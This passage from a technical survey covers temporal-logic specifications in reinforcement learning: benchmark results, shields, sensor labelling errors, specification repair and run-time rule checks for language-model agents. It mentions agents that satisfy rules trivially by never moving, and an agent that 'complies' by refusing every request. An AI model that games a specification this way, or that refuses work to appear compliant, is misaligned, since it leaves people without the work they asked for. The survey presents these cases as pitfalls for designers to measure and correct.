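Splitting a task into subgoals makes rewards more frequent, because the agent earns one at every subgoal. But the best way to reach the current subgoal may be a bad start for the next. Suppose a robot can enter a room by a front door with a 99% chance of success or by a back door with a 90% chance. It then reaches the exit half the time if it came in by the front door, and every time if it came in by the back. A policy optimized only for the first subgoal sends the robot to the front door, so the robot completes the task in 49.5% of runs, compared with 90% if it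 used the back door.

### Familiar and unfamiliar formulas

Guo and colleagues compared these five methods in SpecRLBench, which has 19 environment variants in three groups:

- In a grid of letters, an agent visits some letters and avoids others. There are twelve letters, each in two cells, and the grid wraps around at the edges.
- In a flat area with coloured regions, the robot is a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "ant". It senses the regions with a laser scanner or a camera, and the regions can move.
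- A robot arm with seven joints reaches into coloured regions in space. The formula can restrict only the gripper or the rest of the arm as well.

The positions of the letters and regions change in every episode. All methods trained for 15 million steps with networks of the same size. The next table shows results for coloured regions, from five training seeds with 100 test runs each. The unfamiliar formulas did not appear in training and are longer, with five targets instead of two or three. The last column is a rough estimate of the success rate expected from the extra length alone, if every target were equally difficult.

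| Method | Familiar: success | Familiar: violation | Unfamiliar: success | Unfamiliar: violation | Success expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 21% | 4% | 40% | 35% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 9% | 63% | 11% | 73% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 6% | 69% | 15% | 85% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 9% | 71% | 13% | 72% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 96% | 1% | 96% |

The performance of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL drops about as much as it would if the extra targets were added to familiar formulas. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings drop considerably more, which suggests that their encodings of the whole remaining task don't generalize well to formulas with new structures. Some runs also failed because they reached the 1,000-step limit.

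The other environments show a similar pattern. On unfamiliar formulas, LTL2Action succeeded in 1% of runs in the letter environment and none in the arm environment, while GenZ-LTL succeeded in 94% and nearly 100%, respectively. The researchers who built the benchmark also developed GenZ-LTL, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Endless tasks caused far more violations. In patrols of the form `G F blue and G F green and G not (yellow or magenta)`, GCRL-LTL violated the formula in 46% of runs, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the high rates to the way GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL handle forbidden regions. Both use a threshold to decide when a region is too dangerous, and a threshold that works well for one formula may work poorly for another.

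Longer and more complicated formulas were harder to satisfy in the letter grid. The success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as the number of targets rose from two to ten. Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often when it had to avoid more letters at once, though it still had the fewest violations. Robots that were harder to control, camera images, a limited field of view and moving regions all lowered success and raised violations.

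Every test formula in SpecRLBench used letters or colours that appeared in training, so the benchmark measures how well a policy handles new combinations of known propositions. Guo and colleagues list handling entirely new propositions as an open problem.

### Learning without the automaton

The Actor-Predictor method of Brozovich and colleagues uses a predictor network instead of building an automaton. The predictor takes the whole history of the episode as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses the action based on the current state and the predictor's internal features. These features are meant to contain the same information as an automaton's state, because a good prediction depends on how much of the task the agent has completed.

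They prove that an optimal policy can use these features instead of the automaton, assuming that the task has a deterministic automaton that accepts when it reaches a certain state and that the predictor's error is at most some ε. Any two automaton states must also differ by more than 4ε in their chance of success from the same position.

The last condition is hard to meet. For an automaton with 137 states that can all occur in one position, the 137 probabilities have to fit between 0 and 1 with gaps of more than 4ε, so ε must be below 0.0018. The condition can also fail even if the predictor is perfectly accurate. Suppose Pac-Man has to eat two foods in any order, has eaten one, and stands exactly halfway between their locations in a symmetrical maze. His chance of success is the same whichever food he has eaten, but the direction he has to turn is different. Many states also look alike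 early in training, when nearly every chance of success is close to zero. The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training finds it.

The experiments were more encouraging than these conditions suggest. One of them used a simulated four-legged robot with the specification

`G F blue and G F purple and G (not orange or F yellow) and G not red and G not collision`

Episodes lasted 135 seconds, or 675 decisions, because shorter ones made the rewards too rare. Over five seeds, Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for the counterfactual replay of Voloshin and colleagues, both of which were given the automaton. Actor-Predictor also took the longest to converge. A simple classifier identified the correct automaton state from the predictor's features 99.6% of the time. Brozovich and colleagues don't report how often the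 robot entered the red area or collided, so the results show little about safety.

Another task can't be represented by any finite automaton. In a 10 by 10 grid, the agent has to perform task a any number of times and then task b the same number of times. A finite automaton can't count without limit, so CyclER used one that stopped at 15 repetitions and had 137 states. One would expect this size if the automaton counts both tasks separately. The size then grows with the square of the limit, which is inconvenient but much slower than double-exponential growth.

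Actor-Predictor reached nine repetitions in four of five runs and only one in the fifth. CyclER reached two. When the most successful episodes were not given much more weight, Actor-Predictor reached only one repetition.

The method still needs a way to decide after each episode whether the agent satisfied the specification. For LTL on short episodes, a program can check this from the labels. A finite episode can't show that the agent would patrol forever, so the experiments count how often the agent completes the task within the time limit.

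### Guarantees in the largest demonstrations

The most ambitious experiments of 2025 and 2026 typically prove something about one component and measure the rest.

| Demonstration | What remains guaranteed | What the researchers only measured |
|---|---|---|
| SpecRLBench: unfamiliar formulas for mobile robots and a seven-joint arm | Nothing about the learned policies | Success and violation rates |
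| Actor-Predictor on a four-legged robot | A suitable policy exists, if the predictor can tell all automaton states apart | Average reward |
| Counterfactual and hindsight replay for a simulated car | Nothing about the learned policy | Success rate |
| SpecMAGIC with teams of robots | The plan satisfies the specification | Whether the robots follow the plan safely |
| RECREG on Seaquest | A risk limit only if the learned model and backup policy are accurate enough | Reward and violation rate |
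| TempestPy with neural-network policies | A limit on each action's risk where some action meets it, if the model is correct | Reward and total violations |

The TempestPy guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent represents its policy, because the shield checks the action, not the network that proposed it. Only the safety model has to be small. A robot could learn from camera images with a network of any size while the shield uses a safety model with 400 cells and the rule `G not unsafe`. The shield then needs the robot's current cell as input, and a program that infers the cell from the same images can get it wrong.

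## What can go wrong when the formula or its labels are mistaken?

Every guarantee in the earlier sections concerns a formula and a labelling function, not the designer's intent, so a shield that receives the wrong cell can permit a fatal step without contradicting any theorem about it. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024), for example, describes a learner that completes a temporal-logic task with the required probability from the first episode on. This guarantee assumes that the labelling function gives the true propositions for every state. If the function labels a rotten plank as ordinary ground, the robot may step on the plank in every episode without contradicting the guarantee.

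### Obeying a rule by staying at home

Suppose a designer worries about slips at high speed and writes `G (not bridge or slow)`, which requires the robot to move slowly whenever it is on the bridge. A robot that never leaves its starting cell satisfies this formula with probability 1, so a learner that maximises the satisfaction probability need not cross.

A traffic rule in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same weakness. `G (not intersection or F green)` requires a green light at some point after the car enters an intersection. A car can satisfy it by never reaching an intersection, or by driving through a red light that later turns green. A car can't satisfy another formula in the paper, `G not collision and F destination`, by staying parked, because it has to reach the destination.

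On the bridge, adding `F target` has the same effect. A tester should also count how often the robot crossed the bridge. If 10,000 test episodes contain no violation but the robot crossed the bridge in only 40 of them, the tests show only that fewer than about 7% of crossings break the rule.

### A rule that no policy can satisfy

Suppose the designer writes `F target and G not (bridge or unsafe)`, but the bridge is the only way to the target. The highest possible satisfaction probability is 0, so every policy is optimal, including one that walks off the edge, and a PAC guarantee doesn't rule any of them out. The robot never receives a reward during training, but the same thing can happen when a task is possible and needs more exploration, so the two are hard to tell apart.

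A contradiction inside the formula, such as `F target and G not target`, can be detected before training because the automaton accepts no run. The bridge formula is consistent, and a robot could satisfy it on a map with a second crossing. To detect its conflict with the actual map, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible. A separate shield for `G not unsafe` keeps the robot away from the edge even if it cannot complete the task.

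Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, use a simple check that catches both kinds of bad rule. They train language models to write robot plans, and they keep a constraint only if it passes two tests:

1. A planner's solution to the task without the constraint violates the constraint. Otherwise the constraint may change nothing.
2. The planner finds another solution that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraint.

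The rule about moving slowly passes if the planner's original solution crosses the bridge at full speed. The ban on the bridge fails the second test. The check depends on which solution the planner finds first, so it can also discard a useful rule that this solution already obeys.

### A sensor that misses one unsafe cell in a hundred

Suppose a shield guarantees zero violations of `G not unsafe`, but the robot's sensor fails to recognise 1% of the unsafe cells it encounters. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one missed cell in 50 encounters is

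1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

The robot still never enters a cell that its sensor labels unsafe, but it may enter an unsafe cell that the sensor mislabels as safe. Over these 50 encounters, the probability that it enters no unsafe cells is now only guaranteed to be at least 60.5%. This bound assumes that the robot enters every mislabeled cell. If it enters one in five of them, the probability rises to about 90.5%.

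A second, independent reading of each cell would reduce the chance of missing one in 50 encounters to about 0.5%. But sensor errors are often not independent. A camera that can't recognise wet steel will miss the same cell on every visit. If the quickest route leads through that cell, the learner has an incentive to take it, and a 99% accurate sensor can then lead to a violation in every episode.

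A single false alarm sends the automaton into its sink state. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, about 18% of faultless 20-step runs would therefore receive no reward.

### Beliefs instead of labels

A learner can account for labelling errors if the labels come with probabilities. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), the labelling function gives the probability of each proposition, given the sensor readings. The agent can then keep a belief (a probability for each state of the reward machine) instead of a single state.

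On the narrow bridge, each step ends in an unsafe cell with probability 0.06. If the sensor misses 1% of these cells and never gives a false alarm, the probability that a step without an alarm was nevertheless unsafe is

0.06 × 0.01 / (0.94 + 0.06 × 0.01) ≈ 0.064%.

After three such steps, the robot should assign a probability of about 0.19% to the violation state. The sensor reports a safe crossing in 83.2% of attempts, and the true rate is 83.1%. Here, the sensor's error rate affects the satisfaction probability.

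A cruder bound works for every LTL formula. If the probability of any wrong label during a run is at most η, the true satisfaction probability differs from the one calculated with the sensor's labels by at most η, because a run with no wrong labels gets the same verdict either way. This bound is useful for short runs, but on an endless patrol with a constant error rate, a wrong label is certain to occur eventually, so η is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Both calculations also need the sensor's true error rate, which the designer has to measure under the robot's operating conditions.

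Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, looks for a machine that minimizes its length plus a penalty for each recorded run it fails to explain. It concentrates on runs with little uncertainty, so a doubtful sensor reading need not add a rule to the machine. The learner uses the belief to decide when to replace the machine and to give additional rewards for progress.

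Prob-IRM performed about as well as learners with handcrafted machines and better than a recurrent neural network, at several noise levels and in both discrete and continuous environments. These results measure how well the agents learned their tasks, but they don't bound the satisfaction probability. The 2024 version also assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended. This is reasonable if a run ends when a robot falls off a bridge, but not if it ends when the robot enters a forbidden room without anyone noticing.

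### Repairing assumptions during operation

A shield can also fail because the environment breaks an assumption. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1"), a fragment of LTL. A GR(1) formula has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Each side can contain conditions on the start, rules that every step must satisfy, and conditions of the form `G F p`. Constructing a controller takes polynomial time for a GR(1) formula, compared with double-exponential time for full LTL.

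Their first example is a pump in a mine. After high water, the pump has to run at the next step, and after methane it has to be off because of the risk of an explosion:

`G (not highwater or X pump) and G (not methane or X not pump)`

The two rules conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. When a monitor detects both at once, the method repairs the specification:

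1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
2. A second program checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If not, the first program weakens the guarantees as well.
4. The second program computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The researchers trained agents under the original assumption, then tested them in an environment that violated it.

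| Controller | Compliance in training | Compliance in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with a repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, no shield | 100% | 1% | −780 |

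Compliance here means satisfying the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the originals. The repaired rule lets the water stay high while methane is present. A designer might prefer that to an explosion, but logic alone doesn't justify the choice, since dropping the methane rule during high water would also resolve the conflict. The monitor also depends on labels, so a false methane alarm could weaken a rule that needed no repair.

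Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water always to clear eventually. No controller could guarantee this, because methane might remain forever. They therefore added the assumption that two-step periods without methane keep recurring. This made the specification achievable, but if methane does remain forever, the assumption is false and the conditional formula is trivially true even while the mine floods.

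In a version of the Atari game Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repairing shield kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and relaxed only goals that had become impossible, such as reaching some of the divers. It prevented every oxygen failure, while the static shield failed every time. Its average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen model from the start, but the difference is within the uncertainty of five training runs. Two safe-learning methods without shields also never ran out of oxygen, but they earned only about 20.

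### Asking which runs are acceptable

Someone who can't write the formula `F target` can usually still see that a robot that never moves is useless. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses such judgements to find a formula of finite-trace LTL. The learner lists all formulas up to a size limit that are consistent with the labels so far. It picks two of them, searches for a run that satisfies only one, and has a teacher label that run as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every formula inconsistent with it.

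For example, a run in which the robot stays at the start trivially satisfies `G (not bridge or slow)`, which requires the robot to be slow whenever it is on the bridge. The run violates the same rule with `F target` added, which also requires the robot to reach the target eventually. If the teacher rejects the run, this rules out the first rule.

The experiments used 36 target formulas and a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. When the learner compared all remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in simulated environments, including an initial sample of up to ten. Correct hints, such as "something required is missing", reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. When the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. A single wrong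 label from a human teacher would permanently eliminate the correct formula.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this systematic comparison. A faster version of the comparison, which compared only three candidates per round, returned a wrong formula in 135 environment runs. Checking each of these formulas on up to 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The others disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, but a trained agent doesn't act at random and may seek out the situations where they disagree.

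Even a correctly learned formula may hold only in one environment. In a taxi simulation, the learner can't distinguish `F delivered` from `F (pickup and F delivered)`, because every delivery there requires a pickup. The two formulas could have different meanings in a city where passengers sometimes change taxis.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method that uses comparisons between behaviours, rankings and demonstrations to learn weights for how important each part of a formula is. The weights don't affect whether a run counts as safe, so a person's preferences can't weaken a safety rule or correct a mistaken one.

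Language models can also write formulas from instructions. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) repairs such formulas until they comply with given safety rules, meaning that every run that satisfies the formula also satisfies the rules. This test alone would accept a contradictory formula, because no run satisfies it. On 1,000 navigation tasks, a score for how well the formulas preserved the original goals fell from 94.7% to 91.1% over three stages of training that put increasing weight on safety.

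### Learning a limit together with the policy

*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) addresses the case where the designer knows the form of a rule but not its numbers, for instance that speed must always stay below some limit. The learner estimates the limit from runs labelled safe or unsafe, trains a policy under that estimate, and requests labels for 50 new runs. It repeats this until enough of the new runs are safe.

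| Task | True limit | Learned limit | Violations per episode: limit known | Violations: limit learned | Violations: no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay between two boundaries | −1.20 and 1.00 | −0.93 and 1.06 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 390 |
| Avoid eight hazards | 16 coordinates | 16 estimates | 4.9 | 24.3 | 49 |
| Running robot | Speed 3.21 | Speed 3.35 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 958 |

Learning the limit prevented most violations in two of the three tasks. In the hazard task, the learned rule misclassified about 5% of labelled runs, yet the robot committed five times as many violations as one given the true rule. The hazards have a radius of 0.4 units, and one learned hazard was about 0.6 units from the real one, so the robot could cross most of the real hazard without penalty.

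The three tasks took about 450, 850 and 300 new labels on average. A program that knew the true rule supplied these labels in place of a human expert. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a safe policy.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language model that plans a robot's actions or calls software tools can also break rules about order, such as "check the customer's identity before paying a refund". According to *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), most methods that impose logical rules on generated sequences do so when the model is in use, not during training.

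SLoSa constrains training itself with rules written in PDDL3, a planning language whose operators, such as "always" and "sometime-before", play a similar role to those of LTL. The model writes a plan with one action per line, and a verifier matches each line to a defined action and computes its effects. Propositions such as "nut 1 is tight" come from the resulting symbolic state, so no one has to interpret free text. But they describe the planned state, so "nut 1 is tight" can be true in the plan while the real nut is still loose.

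After training on examples, the model writes several plans for each task and learns from the verifier's rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Safety violation | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe, but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe and reaches the goal | 1 |

This ranking doesn't make safety a hard constraint. A model that succeeds 60% of the time and violates a rule 40% of the time gets an average reward of about 0.4, while one that is always safe but never reaches the goal gets about −0.2. In four planning domains, training raised the success rate of three small models to between 70.5% and 76%. At least 24% of plans still failed in some way, so Xu and colleagues still use the verifier after training to reject them.

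*LAD-VF* (2025) describes earlier work that converted plans into automata and fine-tuned language models on the number of specifications each plan satisfied. Breaking a rule about collisions lowers this count no more than breaking a rule about tidiness. LAD-VF instead improves the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-calling agents on rewards that automated evaluators compute for whole runs, so safety depends on those evaluators rather than on a temporal formula.

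Run-time checks have produced stronger results for tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which checks an agent's sequence of calls against temporal rules and makes the model generate a different call if the next one would break a rule. With open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without checks, 74% and 82% with two rival systems, and 100% with Agent-C. With closed commercial models, Agent-C raised average compliance from 81% to 100%.

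An agent that refuses every request would comply perfectly with the rules, so the researchers separately count the tasks that agents complete while following them. Tool calls have a fixed format, which makes them much easier to label than camera images. But a proposition such as "identity checked" can still be wrong if it is marked true whenever the agent calls the checking tool, even if the tool returns an error.
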